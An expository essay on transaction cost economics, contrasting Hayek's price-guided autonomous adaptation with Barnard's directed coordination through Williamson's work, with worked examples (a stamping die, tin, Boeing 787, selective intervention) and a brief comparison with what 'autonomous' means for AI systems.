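# Autonomous and coordinated adaptation to disturbances in markets, firms and AI systems

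## The problem of adapting when contracts are incomplete

Autonomous and coordinated adaptation are two ways of responding to change. In autonomous adaptation, each party responds on its own to signals such as prices. In coordinated adaptation, someone with authority over all the parties directs a joint adjustment. The distinction comes from transaction cost economics, which compares the ways people organise their dealings with one another, and the American economist Oliver Williamson did more than anyone to develop it.

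Suppose a washing-machine maker wants a steel door of an unusual shape. Ten metal-stamping firms bid, and one wins a five-year contract at a fixed price per door. It then spends 2 million dollars on a die, the shaped tool that presses sheet steel into that form. The door fits no other company's machines, so the stamping firm can sell it only to this buyer. In the second year, the buyer's engineers discover that a deeper door would stop a leak. Reworking the die would cost the stamping firm 300,000 dollars, and the better door would be worth a million to the buyer, so both firms could gain from the change. But the contract has no terms for a new door, only drawings of the old one, a price and a delivery schedule.

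The redesign is a disturbance, meaning a change after the parties have agreed that their terms do not cover or handle wrongly. The agreement is an incomplete contract because it does not settle what the parties should do in every situation. Somebody now has to work out whether to rework the die, how soon, and at whose expense.

### What a transaction costs

*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) defines a transaction as the transfer of a good or service from one separable stage of production to another, here the movement of doors from the stamping plant to the assembly plant. Williamson compared transaction costs to friction in a machine. Unlike production costs such as steel, electricity and wages, they are what the parties spend on planning, monitoring and adapting the exchange, plus what they lose by doing those things badly.

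The parties incur some of these costs before signing, as they draft and negotiate the agreement and build in safeguards, and others afterwards. Williamson imagines a contract that stipulates x when, in hindsight, the parties should have done y. In the example, x is the old door and y the deeper one. To move from x to y, they have to bargain over who keeps the gain, and they may stall or bluff for months. They may pay an arbitrator, or settle for a partial fix, such as a thicker rubber seal that stops half the leak. Williamson (2005) argued in *The Economics of Governance* that the main costs of running a contract come from maladaptation, the loss from staying out of line with changed circumstances.

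Few transaction costs appear in anyone's accounts. Williamson argued that nobody needs the absolute figure, because the question is which of two arrangements costs less, and a rough comparison can often answer that. Researchers therefore almost never measure transaction costs directly. They check whether firms use each arrangement for the kinds of transaction the theory predicts, which is workable but provides only indirect evidence.

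### Why the contract has gaps

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that the longer a contract runs, the harder it is to forecast, and the less sense it makes for the buyer to specify what the supplier must do. The supplier may not mind which of several things it does, while the buyer does mind but does not yet know which it will want. The two therefore agree on the limits of what the buyer may ask and leave the details until later. Williamson generalised the point by drawing on the economist and organisation theorist Herbert Simon, who described people as "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". On this view, every complex contract has gaps, even if able lawyers draft it.

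Drafting is also expensive. The washing-machine maker could have listed forty possible doors in the contract with a price for each, but it would have paid engineers and lawyers to work out thirty-nine doors it would never order. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, draw on a model by Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis in which the parties choose how much to spend on design before they sign, and settle on less complete contracts for more complex projects.

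A written term protects a party only if a judge can establish the facts on which it depends. If the contract obliged the buyer to pay "the reasonable cost" of any redesign, the stamping firm would know its true cost, but a judge would have to rely on invoices and two experts who disagree. Tadelis and Williamson list courts' inability to fill gaps quickly and knowledgeably among the conditions that make incomplete contracts hazardous. Williamson cites the legal scholar Marc Galanter, who says that parties resolve most disputes, including many they could take to court, by avoidance, self-help and similar means.

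Some parties to incomplete contracts promise to treat each other fairly. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company that made both sides jointly responsible for curing any "inequitable condition" that hurt one of them. Its drafters plainly knew that they could not foresee three decades of coal prices, but they did not rely on goodwill alone. The party that claimed an inequity had to supply data to support its claim, and if the two could not agree within sixty days, the matter went to arbitration.

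The reason for that caution is opportunism, which Williamson defines as the pursuit of self-interest with guile, such as overstating a cost or hiding a cheaper method. He claims only that some people behave this way some of the time and that it is hard to identify them beforehand. In his account, the problem requires both opportunism and limited foresight. People with perfect foresight could write a complete contract, so guile would gain them nothing, while honest people with limited foresight could sign a general promise to share information and cooperate, and keep it.

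The economist Richard Langlois objected that limited foresight must then be the whole explanation, since the contracting problem disappears without it. Williamson answers that the problem also disappears without opportunism. This answer is fair but limited, and he concedes that honest parties would still miss opportunities and make mistakes. He adds that common ownership would not remedy those mistakes. That claim is harder to accept without argument, because two honest firms can still adjust in incompatible ways.

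### How one supplier among many becomes hard to replace

The die is a specific asset. Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses value outside one relationship, and the die would lose nearly all its value because any other customer would treat it as scrap. A plant that a supplier builds next door to its customer is also a specific asset, as is capacity that it adds for one large buyer. Skills can be specific too, even if nobody decides to invest in them, because the parties pick them up while working together, as Tadelis and Williamson point out.

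Before the contract was awarded, ten firms could have made the door, and if the buyer had asked for the deeper version then, competition would have kept its price close to cost. In the second year, a new supplier would have to cut its own die and learn to run it, which might cost the buyer 900,000 dollars in total. The current supplier can therefore ask for up to 900,000 dollars for work that costs it 300,000. Williamson calls this change from many bidders to a single buyer and supplier the fundamental transformation.

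The stamping firm also depends on its buyer, because it cannot sell its die or its doors to anyone else and its contract comes up for renewal in three years. Two parties are bilaterally dependent when neither can replace the other without loss. Buyers and sellers of standard screws are not bilaterally dependent, so a screw maker can keep a customer for twenty years only by matching its rivals' offers throughout.

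Disturbances cause trouble when assets are specific, and large disturbances cause more than small ones. If nothing changed, the stamping firm would press the same door for five years at the agreed price, and the contract would be complete enough. Disturbances would also do little harm if the buyer could turn to nine other firms. Williamson expects a party to abandon the spirit of cooperation and insist on the letter of the contract when the gain from doing so exceeds the discounted value of continuing the relationship. If the stamping firm expects future business worth 2 million dollars today, it will probably rework the die for a modest profit. If the buyer is about to close the product line, the firm has much less to lose by holding out for the full 900,000 dollars.

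Familiarity can also help. People who deal with each other for years develop a shared shorthand and sometimes trust, and individuals on either side may refuse to take unfair advantage of the other, even when their employers would profit. Williamson cites Thomas Palay's studies of transportation contracts as evidence that negotiators' personal honour gives specialised dealings an added safeguard. The parties can also choose how much risk to accept. The buyer could have ordered a more standard door that several firms could stamp, though it would not have worked as well.

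### Market and hierarchy as two packages

A governance structure is the arrangement under which people run a relationship and fill the gaps in its contract. The washing-machine maker has been using the market, where two independent companies deal by contract. It could instead buy the stamping firm or build its own press shop. Either would create what Williamson calls hierarchy, in which successive stages of work have a common owner and an authority that can direct them. *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture (Williamson, 2009), describes markets and hierarchies by the same set of attributes. One is incentive intensity, the share of its own gains and losses that a party keeps.

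| | Market | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive intensity | Strong: each company keeps the profit or loss of its own stage | Weak: the stage does not keep its own profit |
| Administrative control | Weak: neither company can give the other orders | Strong: a coordinator directs both stages |
| Settling disputes | Courts apply legal rules and award damages | The firm settles disputes itself, and courts decline to hear them |

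When one company owns both plants, they can redesign the door without negotiating a price. A manager over both plants, whom Tadelis and Williamson call the interface coordinator, tells the press shop to rework the die. This power to settle a matter by order, without negotiation or appeal to a court, is called fiat. Coase had already written, similarly, that when the buyer decides the details of the work within the limits of the contract, the relationship may be what he called a firm.

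The attributes come as a package because each depends on the others. A press shop manager who kept the shop's profit would lose money whenever the coordinator's orders raised its costs, and would fight those orders. Tadelis and Williamson call strong incentives together with strong control a recipe for conflict. They therefore regard the weak incentives inside firms as deliberate, since managers with little to lose from a change are more willing to accept it. American courts hear disputes between companies over price or delay, but they refuse to hear the same disputes between two divisions of one company. If a division head could appeal to a judge, the coordinator's orders would no longer settle disputes.

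Hierarchy has drawbacks. The press shop has less reason to look for savings when it does not keep them, and each stage that a company takes over gives its top managers more to supervise. Long-term contracts with their own safeguards, such as the coal contract with its arbitration clause, fall between markets and hierarchy, and Williamson calls them hybrids. Cost-plus contracts are another mixture. The supplier does broadly what the buyer asks because the buyer reimburses its costs. These contracts combine weak incentives with weak control, and companies use them less often.

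Economists once explained common ownership mainly by technology. Their classic example was the steelworks, where making steel beside the blast furnace saves the fuel needed to reheat the iron. Williamson's objection, which seems right, is that this saving requires only that the two plants be next to each other, and two companies could own them. Separate ownership becomes awkward because neither company can replace the other as a trading partner when something changes.

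### Where the theory came from

In the 1930s the economist John R. Commons proposed the transaction as the basic unit of economics, and Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Coase's answer, that using the price mechanism has a cost, had little effect for decades. When economists did take up transaction costs, they could use them to explain any practice after the fact, which gave the idea a bad name. *The Vertical Integration of Production* (Williamson, 1971) began to address this problem by naming features, above all asset specificity, that would make some transactions costlier than others to run through a market. Williamson had by then spent a year advising the antitrust division of the US Justice Department, where he saw lawyers treat unfamiliar contracts as evidence of monopoly.

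The paper also treated adaptation to disturbances as the central problem of economic organisation, a view Williamson found in both Friedrich Hayek's work on markets and Chester Barnard's work on management. Two neighbouring theories of contract, agency theory and mechanism design, instead study how to align the parties' incentives before they sign. Williamson reads them as assuming that courts will then enforce the bargain at no cost, which would let the parties deal with the whole future when they sign. He doubted that assumption about courts, and the door example shows why the doubt matters, because no bonus scheme written in the first year could have set a price for a design that nobody had yet thought of.

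The two companies with the leak can each act for themselves and bargain with each other, or an authority over both can decide for them. When a person's instructions to an AI system turn out not to cover the case at hand, the person faces a similar choice between letting the system use its own judgment and requiring it to wait for direction. In both cases, the question is who should decide when something unforeseen happens.

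## Adapting independently and adapting under direction

In a 1945 article about prices, the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued for letting each party decide for itself. He was not replying to Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, whose 1938 book about management, *The Functions of the Executive*, had argued for putting someone in charge.

Williamson (1991), in *Strategizing, Economizing, and Economic Organization*, labelled the two responses to disturbances (A), for autonomy, and (C), for coordination. In adaptation (A), each buyer and seller takes the price as given, because none is big enough to move it. A system needs adaptation (C) when its parts would respond to a disturbance in conflicting ways if each acted separately.

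### Hayek's argument from scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was arguing against the central planning of whole economies. Economists often treated the use of resources as a calculation, in which somebody knows the resources, the techniques and what people want, and works out the best plan. Hayek objected that nobody ever has all those data. His argument has five steps:

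1. Economic problems arise only from change. While things go on as people expected, nobody needs a new plan.
2. The facts that matter for a change lie scattered among many people, and each of them knows something about their own circumstances that the others do not.
3. Those people cannot pass all of it to a central office in time for the office to decide well.
4. A person on the spot does need some news of the wider world, but only how scarce things have become compared with one another. A price supplies that.
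5. The people on the spot should therefore make the decisions, with prices to guide them.

The knowledge Hayek had in mind was more ordinary than scientific knowledge. He mentions the shipper who makes a living from half-empty steamers, and the estate agent who deals entirely in temporary opportunities. Experts might know every general rule of engineering and still not know that a certain machine is idle on Tuesdays. Statistics do not solve the problem, because they combine things that differ in place or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

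Hayek illustrated the price mechanism with tin. Either someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has gone, and Hayek stressed that the users need not know which. He gave no figures, but invented ones make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose three firms each use 100 tonnes a year, and a mine that supplied 60 of the 300 tonnes closes. A can maker could save 40 tonnes by using a thinner coating, at a cost of 3 dollars per kilo saved. A maker of pewter mugs could save 20 tonnes by making fewer mugs, at a cost of 5 dollars per kilo. The third firm makes solder for electronics and would lose 40 dollars for every kilo it went without.

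The firms bid for the remaining tin, and the price rises by 6 dollars a kilo. The can maker and the mug maker find it cheaper to save tin than to buy it, and between them they save the missing 60 tonnes. The solder maker pays the higher price and uses as much tin as before. Doing without the missing tin costs the firms 220,000 dollars in total. If an official who knew only that tin was a fifth short had cut every firm's supply by a fifth, it would have cost them 960,000 dollars, most of it at the solder maker.

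Hayek granted that a single mind with all the information might conceivably match the market. But an official in that role would have had to find out about the can coating, which the can maker's own engineers may never have looked into until tin became expensive. The official would also have had to follow the effects on other materials. When some can makers switch to aluminium, its price rises and other users of aluminium start to economise. Hayek was impressed that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction although nobody has given an order and hardly anyone knows the cause. He did not claim that the adjustment is perfect.

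### Where prices fall short

The tin example works because tin has a price that moves. Hayek conceded that the system works less well as prices become more rigid, though he expected changes in other contract terms to make up for some of this. But when a large power station fails, electricity supply has to match demand again far faster than traders can agree on a new price, so grid operators keep other stations in reserve and call on them directly.

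The deeper washing-machine door had no market price. The stamping firm could have asked for any amount up to 900,000 dollars, but that amount would have reflected how hard it was for the buyer to leave, so the buyer could not have learned from it how scarce steel or press time was. Tin has thousands of users, so its price reflects conditions across the trade.

Prices also leave out harm to people who neither buy nor sell. If a rise in the price of tin leads a miner to dredge a riverbed, that price does not include the losses of the people who fish downstream. Coase argued in 1960 that this would not matter if bargaining were free, because the miner and the fishers would reach an efficient deal whoever held the rights to the river. Tadelis and Williamson think the main lesson is that economists should study a world in which bargaining is costly. Two hundred fishing families will struggle to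 reach a deal with a mining company, so the miner can respond sensibly to the price and still cause losses greater than the value of the tin.

G. B. Richardson, an Oxford economist, argued in *Information and Investment* (1960) that a firm deciding whether to build a plant needs to know what other firms are going to build. If its rivals all spot the same opportunity, there may be no profit left for any of them. If nobody makes the goods its product depends on, it will have nothing it can sell. Today's prices reflect today's plants and stocks, so a firm can learn little from prices about what others intend.

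Tadelis and Williamson's own example of autonomous adaptation runs into this problem. When petrol prices rose sharply in 2008, car companies invested in vehicles that ran on alternative energy. A carmaker could learn from petrol prices that drivers would want to burn less petrol, but not whether anyone would build charging stations. A firm considering building them could not find out whether there would be cars to charge. Both might wait, even though both would profit if both went ahead. Tesla avoided this problem by opening its own charging stations from 2012, which put the two investments under one management.

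Firms also coordinate by announcing their plans, buying stakes in one another and signing long contracts, and Richardson himself later emphasized this kind of cooperation. A defender of Hayek can cite these practices in reply, but that concedes Richardson's point about prices, because firms that cooperate in these ways have stopped responding separately to prices. The practices do show that common ownership is not the only remedy.

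### Barnard's argument for direction

Barnard studied how organisations survive in changing surroundings. He thought an organisation has to keep readjusting its internal processes, and he was interested in how managers deliberately bring this about. Williamson compared this with Hayek's article and added the contrast with adaptation through prices.

The best response for one party sometimes depends on what another party does at the same moment. Each sees its own signals and does not know what the other intends, so two sensible responses can cancel each other out. The parties could negotiate a joint response, but they may not have time. A person who can see both sides, and whose instructions both accept, can choose compatible responses and put them into effect at once.

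Suppose a storm brings down one of the two telephone cables between a pair of towns. The traffic staff move every call to the surviving cable. The line crew, having noticed that the storm damaged that cable too, take it out of service to repair it before it fails. Each decision makes sense on its own, but together they cut off calls between the towns. A supervisor over both teams could make the crew wait until midnight, or have the traffic staff hold back most of the calls while the crew works. Either plan would work, and which one the supervisor picks matters less than having both teams follow it.

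But the supervisor has to hear about the damage and the calls in time, so Hayek's doubts about central offices also apply here, on a smaller scale. Economists have since modeled how much a coordinator can learn from people on the spot.

### Why anyone follows the order

Courts help make orders final inside a firm by staying out of its internal disputes, but Barnard argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. He sorted orders into those a person would clearly refuse, those on the borderline and those the person would follow without question, which he called the zone of indifference. A lineman expects his supervisor to send him to one road or another and hardly cares which, but he would refuse to climb a pole in a lightning storm. The more the rewards of a job exceed its burdens, the wider the zone.

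Simon (1951) modeled this idea in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*. Under a sales contract, a worker promises one particular task for a stated sum. Under an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, from within an agreed range. The employer gains by waiting because it is clearer later which task is needed.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the comparison. A shop owner wants an assistant for Friday, when a delivery has a 50% chance of arriving. Serving customers is worth $100 to her either way. Unpacking is worth $160 if the delivery arrives and nothing if it doesn't. Serving costs the assistant the equivalent of $30 in effort, and unpacking costs $40.

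- With a sales contract for serving, the two of them have 100 − 30 = 70 dollars to share.
- With a sales contract for unpacking, they have 80 − 40 = 40 dollars on average.
- With an employment contract, the owner orders unpacking if the lorry comes (160 − 40 = 120) and serving if it does not (70), so they have 95 dollars on average.

The employment contract is worth 25 dollars more than the better of the two sales contracts, and the wage decides how they split the difference. But suppose the boxes are so heavy that unpacking costs the assistant 140 dollars. Once the wage is agreed, the owner will still order it, because unpacking is worth 160 dollars to her and serving only 100, and she does not bear the assistant's cost. The average value of the employment contract then falls to (20 + 70) ÷ 2 = 45 dollars, which is less than the sales contract for serving. In this example, they should leave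 unpacking out of the range of orders whenever it costs the assistant more than 90 dollars. In the model, authority is worthwhile when the employer does not yet know what will be needed and the worker does not much mind which task is ordered, but it should exclude orders that help the employer a little and hurt the worker a lot.

Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and the employer's moral hazard, meaning the temptation to use authority at the worker's expense. Simon also noted that workers will accept lower pay from an employer they trust to consider their wishes, which gives an employer who will hire again some reason for restraint.

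The model explains why someone would accept direction, but it has only one worker and so no separate responses to coordinate. Coordinating responses was the reason for having a supervisor in the storm. Coase made a similar criticism of his own 1937 article in a lecture fifty years later. He said its main weakness was using employer and employee as the model of the firm, which gave an incomplete picture and misdirected attention. Tadelis and Williamson instead start from two successive stages of production.

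### The Boeing 787

The 787 Dreamliner is a much larger test. According to Tadelis and Williamson, Boeing relied on outside suppliers for this aircraft more than anyone had before. They report that in the last quarter of 2007 the suppliers were preoccupied with their own problems, and sometimes overwhelmed, and neglected Boeing's concerns about the aircraft as a whole. Serious delays followed. They say the trouble eased when Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in the summer of 2009.

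This looks like an example of Barnard's point. An aircraft needs every section before it can fly, and a supplier that looks only at its own costs and schedule does not see how a month's delay affects everyone else. Tadelis and Williamson conclude that Boeing had neglected the benefits of continuing coordinated adaptation.

The words "preoccupied" and "overwhelmed" point to different problems, however. A preoccupied supplier puts its own affairs first, and an owner can order it to do otherwise, but an overwhelmed supplier can't do the work even under orders. It needs money and engineers, which a new owner may also bring, so the purchase could have helped for that reason rather than because Boeing could now give orders. Nobody knows how late the aircraft, with its largely carbon-fibre fuselage, would have been if Boeing had built it all in-house. Boeing delivered the first one in September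 2011, more than three years behind its original schedule. The case is consistent with Barnard's argument, but it is weak evidence because it concerns one aircraft and comes from a short passage by two advocates of the theory.

### Plans, negotiations and obedience

People make a plan before a disturbance, and coordinated adaptation comes after it. Boeing had a detailed plan for the 787, which its suppliers' troubles upset. In a fire drill, people on each floor learn which staircase to use, which is enough if the fire starts where the drill assumed. If it starts in the staircase and a warden sends everyone up to the roof, the warden is directing a coordinated adaptation. Hayek used "planning" broadly enough to include competition, which he described as planning by many separate people, so in his usage, calling something planning does not specify who decides.

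People can also make their decisions fit without anyone in charge. The Nevada coal contract, for example, left buyer and seller to look for a remedy together first. Peters (2020), in *The challenge of policy coordination*, quotes the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who calls a set of decisions coordinated if adjustments among them avoid or reduce the harm that one does to another, a definition that doesn't require anyone in charge. Peters also uses Fritz Scharpf's distinction between negative coordination, in which organisations merely avoid conflict, and positive coordination, in which they look for solutions that benefit them all. The two telephone teams could have achieved negative coordination by calling each other once, while the two firms needed positive coordination for the washing-machine door.

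Williamson's adaptation (C) covers complex contracts as well as adjustment within firms, so it includes some negotiated adjustment. It is clearer to reserve "coordinated adaptation" for adjustments that somebody directs, because a negotiation can end in deadlock, which an order is meant to prevent.

People can also obey without adapting. The assistant who unpacks boxes every Friday because the owner once told him to is following a routine. People can even make things worse by carrying out an order exactly, as the line crew would if the supervisor had sent them out without asking about the calls. A supervisor depends on people volunteering what they know, which is hard to command. Simon (1991) complained in *Organizations and Markets* that accounts built only on ideas such as transaction costs and opportunism ignore authority, identification and coordination. Identification, the attachment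 that makes people treat the organisation's goals as their own, probably accounts for a good deal of what looks like successful direction.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

In economics, "autonomous" describes a party that responds on its own account. The can maker is autonomous because it follows its own signals and keeps the gain or bears the loss. People who work on AI mostly use the word for a system that works with little supervision, carrying out a task without a human approving each step.

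A software agent that orders tin for the can maker overnight, unsupervised, is autonomous in the AI sense. In the economic sense the can maker is the autonomous party, since it sets the aims and pays for the tin. Similarly, if a shelf collapses in an unstaffed warehouse and a control program sends fifty robots around it, the adaptation is coordinated even though no human supervises the robots, because one program redirects them all on the owner's authority. Conversely, a trader who risks her own money but needs a compliance officer's approval for each deal acts on her own account under close supervision.

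Hayek's argument rests on incentives as well as local knowledge. He wanted people to have inducements to do the desirable thing without being told, and a firm that pays for its own tin has one. An AI system may have excellent local knowledge but no stake in the outcome. Evidence that markets adapt well therefore does not, by itself, show that an unsupervised AI system will.

### Williamson's joining of the two arguments

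Williamson held that Hayek and Barnard were each right about different disturbances. Hayek's argument covers those for which prices are what Williamson calls sufficient statistics, meaning that the price contains everything a party needs to know to respond well. This is true of tin but not of the washing-machine door. Williamson thought that a high-performance system needs both kinds of adaptation. He added the "marvel of hierarchy", which he said people had until then scorned, to Hayek's "marvel of the market". He and Tadelis concluded that people should use markets and hierarchies together instead of choosing between them on ideological grounds, as they had in the past.

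Hayek's article is more compatible with combining independent and directed adaptation than its reputation suggests. He wrote that the person on the spot cannot decide on local knowledge alone, and that even a large, highly mechanised plant relies on the market for its roof tiles and stationery. An aircraft maker can likewise let its purchasing staff respond on their own to a rise in the price of aluminium and, in the same week, order two of its plants to change the joint between a wing and a fuselage.

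Williamson also thought that poor organisation costs firms a great deal. He attributed most excess cost to it and to badly adapted operations, and doubted that managers in inefficient firms worked any less hard. To show the scale, he compared two gains from removing waste. Suppose an industry sells q units, and each costs b dollars more than it needs to. Removing the waste saves b × q. If the price then falls by b and sales rise by Δq, the extra sales bring a further gain of ½ × b × Δq. The first gain is 2q/Δq times the second, so if sales rise by a fifth, it is ten times as large. Williamson wrote that the ratio could easily be around ten to one, and that economists had mostly studied the smaller gain. His figure was an illustration rather than a measurement, and the ratio would be lower in an industry where a small price cut brings in many new buyers.

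His test for prices is awkward to apply, because someone has to judge after the disturbance, often in a hurry, whether the price contains enough information to act on. Two independent firms have to judge this separately. Under common ownership the coordinator can judge it for both, but coordinators may be too ready to believe that the plants need their help.

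## What authority adds, and why it cannot be used only when it helps

A supervisor or head office can direct a joint adjustment only if orders carry more weight than requests. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that they do. They argued that an employer who dislikes an employee's work can only fire or sue him, just as a customer can only stop buying from his grocer or sue him for cheating. In their view, a manager who tells a typist to type a letter instead of filing a document is like a shopper who asks a grocer for tuna instead of bread. Each proposes a new deal, and the other side can refuse it and end the relationship.

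If they were right, the washing-machine maker would gain no new power by buying the stamping firm. It could already threaten to take its business elsewhere, but the threat is weak because a new supplier would cost it $900,000.

### What an owner can do that a customer cannot

Williamson's reply rests on the fact that courts hear disputes between two companies but not between two divisions of the same company. *Why Law, Economics, and Organization?* (Williamson, 2005) calls this refusal forbearance and concludes that a firm is its own court of ultimate appeal. In an overview for students, where he answers Alchian and Demsetz by name, Williamson notes that courts make exceptions for fraud, illegality and conflicts of interest.

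An independent supplier that dislikes a customer's demand can insist on the written contract and let the customer sue. A division head has no contract that a judge would enforce against head office, so he can only argue, comply or resign.

Owning the equipment matters too. While the stamping firm is independent, its manager can respond to a bad offer by using his presses for other work. After a sale, the washing-machine maker owns the presses. If the manager refuses its terms, it can have him "reassigned", as Williamson puts it, and keep the presses running under someone else.

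The two sides of this dispute mostly have different cases in mind. A typist in a city full of offices can leave and take her skills with her, so her employer's power over her is not much greater than a shopper's power over a grocer. A division cannot leave, because somebody else owns it. In law, employment lies between the grocer's position and the division's. Courts will hear many complaints from a dismissed employee, but they also expect employees to follow reasonable instructions, which a grocer has no duty to do. Alchian and Demsetz were therefore persuasive about workers who can easily move but wrong about divisions, and a supplier becomes a division when a firm buys it.

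### Why orders need weak incentives

An order can fail even when no court will overturn it. Suppose the manager of the press shop keeps a tenth of the shop's profit. Reworking the die for the deeper door costs the shop 300,000 dollars, so the order costs him 30,000, while the million-dollar benefit goes to another division. He can't sue, but he can report that the presses won't take a deeper die or that the job will take nine months. The coordinator depends on him for the facts and may not be able to tell whether he is right.

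If he were on a salary, he would not have $30,000 at stake, which is why Tadelis and Williamson see weak incentives as a deliberate part of hierarchy.

If head office instead compensated the manager for every order that hurt his shop, they would have to agree on what each order cost him, and he would have an incentive to overstate it. This would bring back the bargaining that common ownership was supposed to end.

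The law also has to suit the incentives. A party that keeps its own profits needs control over its own work and a court that will enforce its contract as written. If a coordinator gives the orders, the courts need to not intervene. A press shop that had a share of the profit but could not go to court could lose a lot from a bad order and would have no protection against it.

However, a salaried manager has less reason to look for savings. So it would be better, if it were possible, to have strong incentives in ordinary weeks and orders in the few weeks that need them.

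### The case for one enormous firm

Economists have long asked why authority can't be used only when it helps. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Knight and Ronald Coase wondered why one big firm doesn't produce everything. In 1983, the economist Tracy Lewis argued that an established firm can always get more out of an input than a newcomer can, because it can use the input exactly as the newcomer would and also coordinate the new production with what it already makes.

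Suppose the stamping firm earns 500,000 dollars a year on its own. Once every five years, something like the deeper door comes up, and a joint change is worth a net 700,000 dollars. As separate companies, the two firms lose half of that to haggling and delay. The washing-machine maker buys the stamping firm, tells its manager to carry on as before and keep the profit, and gives an order only in the fifth year. The stamping business still earns 500,000 dollars in ordinary years, and the combined firm collects the full 700,000 from the change.

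Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, calls it selective intervention when the owner leaves the unit to run itself and overrules it only when that brings a net gain. If this worked, the combined firm would never do worse than the two separate ones and would sometimes do better. The washing-machine maker should then also buy its steel and paint suppliers, and so on until a single firm made everything. No such firm exists, so something in the argument must be wrong.

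### Four promises and how they break

Tadelis and Williamson set out four promises on which the plan depends:

1. The owner lets the unit keep its net receipts, whatever happens.
2. The unit's manager takes due care of the assets, which now belong to the owner.
3. The owner gives orders only when it expects a net gain.
4. The owner reports the gain from each order truthfully and divides it as agreed.

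None of these enforces itself, they argue, unless everyone has perfect information, including an arbiter who works for nothing.

The owner can easily take away the shop's net receipts because the owner controls the accounts. Suppose the shop sells 100,000 doors a year to the assembly division at an internal price, or transfer price, of 20 dollars. Its income is 2 million dollars and its costs are 1.5 million, including 400,000 a year to write off the 2-million-dollar die over five years, so its net receipts are 500,000. Head office then cuts the transfer price to 19 dollars, which reduces the shop's income by 100,000. It also charges the shop 150,000 for a share of the headquarters building and writes off the die over four years instead of five, which adds 100,000 to the yearly cost. The shop's net receipts fall to 150,000 even though nobody has worked any differently.

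If the shop made standard screws, the manager could point to the market price, but nobody else sells these doors. Williamson therefore advises anyone selling a specialised business to its customer to heavily discount any promise of future profits and get as much as possible in the purchase price.

The manager can break his own promise just as easily. Suppose he keeps the shop's net receipts but no longer owns its presses. If he skips a 40,000-dollar overhaul, he keeps the 40,000, and the press wears out two years early, which costs the owner 200,000 dollars. When he owned the firm, both the saving and the loss would have been his. The damage shows up late, perhaps after the manager has taken another job, and the owner will struggle to prove what caused it.

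To show why the owner can't credibly promise to intervene only when it helps, Williamson changes a story from Homer. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he asks to be let go. In Williamson's version, he also tells them to loosen the ropes if the ship is in danger, because no one aboard knows the sea better than he does. When he shouts that he sees danger, the crew can't tell whether he does or whether the song is making him say so. He could leave the judgment to a trusted officer, but the ship would lose Odysseus's knowledge and the officer might put his own interests first. A committee might be safer, but it could decide too late.

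Head office poses the same problem for the press shop. It may declare an emergency because there is one, or because the order would move profit from the shop to another division. The shop can't tell which, and no court will look into it. So the power the owner wanted for rare emergencies also affects ordinary weeks, when the owner meant to leave the shop alone. A manager who expects interference at any time will put less effort into earning profit he may not keep.

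The promise to share gains fails because head office knows far more about them than the shop does. Head office might have agreed to give the shop half the net gain from the deeper door. The shop knows that the new die cost 300,000 dollars, but only head office and the assembly division know how much the leak was costing. If they report the benefit as 500,000 dollars instead of a million, the shop's half falls from 350,000 to 100,000.

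Inventions pose a further difficulty, even for an honest owner. Suppose an assembly engineer suggests a new way to coat the doors and the press shop spends a year making it work. If the press shop were an independent company, it could refuse the assembler's request for a fair share of the profits. Inside one firm, Williamson argues, the request usually succeeds, because fairness seems to require it and large pay gaps between divisions cause resentment. If the idea fails, the shop can ask for relief because it tried the idea at the other division's request. Each decision is reasonable, but over time the shop learns that it will neither keep its gains nor bear its losses.

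Williamson cites a 1984 newspaper report to illustrate how little large firms pay for ideas. Eastman Kodak had paid its employees 3.6 million dollars in one year for money-saving suggestions, which it estimated had saved it 16 million. Williamson called such awards peanuts compared with what an entrepreneur can earn from an innovation.

General Motors tried to keep strong incentives inside a firm. In 1984 it bought Electronic Data Systems, a computer-services company, and issued a special class of GM shares with dividends that depended on EDS's earnings. EDS objected to the transfer prices GM proposed, and Williamson reports that the parties changed the arrangement after long disputes. In 1986 GM paid about 700 million dollars to buy out Ross Perot, the founder of EDS, and his associates. The case fits the argument about transfer prices, though GM kept the special shares for twelve years,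 until it separated from EDS in 1996.

### Objections to the impossibility claim

The press shop example assumes that the stamping firm's manager also owned it, so he had strong incentives that he could lose in an acquisition. But many suppliers already have scattered shareholders and salaried managers, a case Williamson himself raised. A buyer that acquires one of these suppliers seems to gain coordination and give up nothing, so the puzzle about the enormous firm returns.

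Williamson has three answers. Shareholders of a small company can see how it is doing, but after a merger they see mostly the combined results. Salaries follow reported profits with a delay, so a new owner who controls the accounts can still affect managers' pay. A supplier promotes people who bargain well with the customer, whereas a merged firm is more likely to promote people who get along with the other division, and managers will adjust their behaviour to match. All three effects are plausible, but they are much weaker than the effect of losing one's own profits, and Williamson supports them with reasoning rather than measurements. He explains well why owner-managed suppliers stay independent, but his explanation is weaker for other suppliers.

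Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) disagreed with him about what changes when one firm buys another. As Williamson reports their view, ownership carries only the right to make the decisions that the contract left open. Each stage keeps its net receipts whoever owns it. A buyer can audit an independent supplier as well as a subsidiary, so buying the supplier brings neither better information nor more bureaucracy. The harm from a merger comes earlier, when people decide how much to invest. A press shop manager who no longer has the final say expects the owner to claim part of any improvement he makes, so he spends less on improvements.

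Grossman and Hart are right that buyers can audit independent suppliers, as they do under cost-plus contracts. But an independent supplier still chooses its own accounting rules, and its prices change only if it agrees. Grossman and Hart's theory also implies that it matters which firm buys the other, since whichever side gives up the final say will invest less. Williamson thought this hardly matters, because managers end up on salaries either way. He thought that manufacturing firms looked more like his theory than theirs, but he conceded that appearances don't settle the question and that researchers should check the data. Both theories imply that one enormous firm would do badly, so that prediction can't be used to choose between them.

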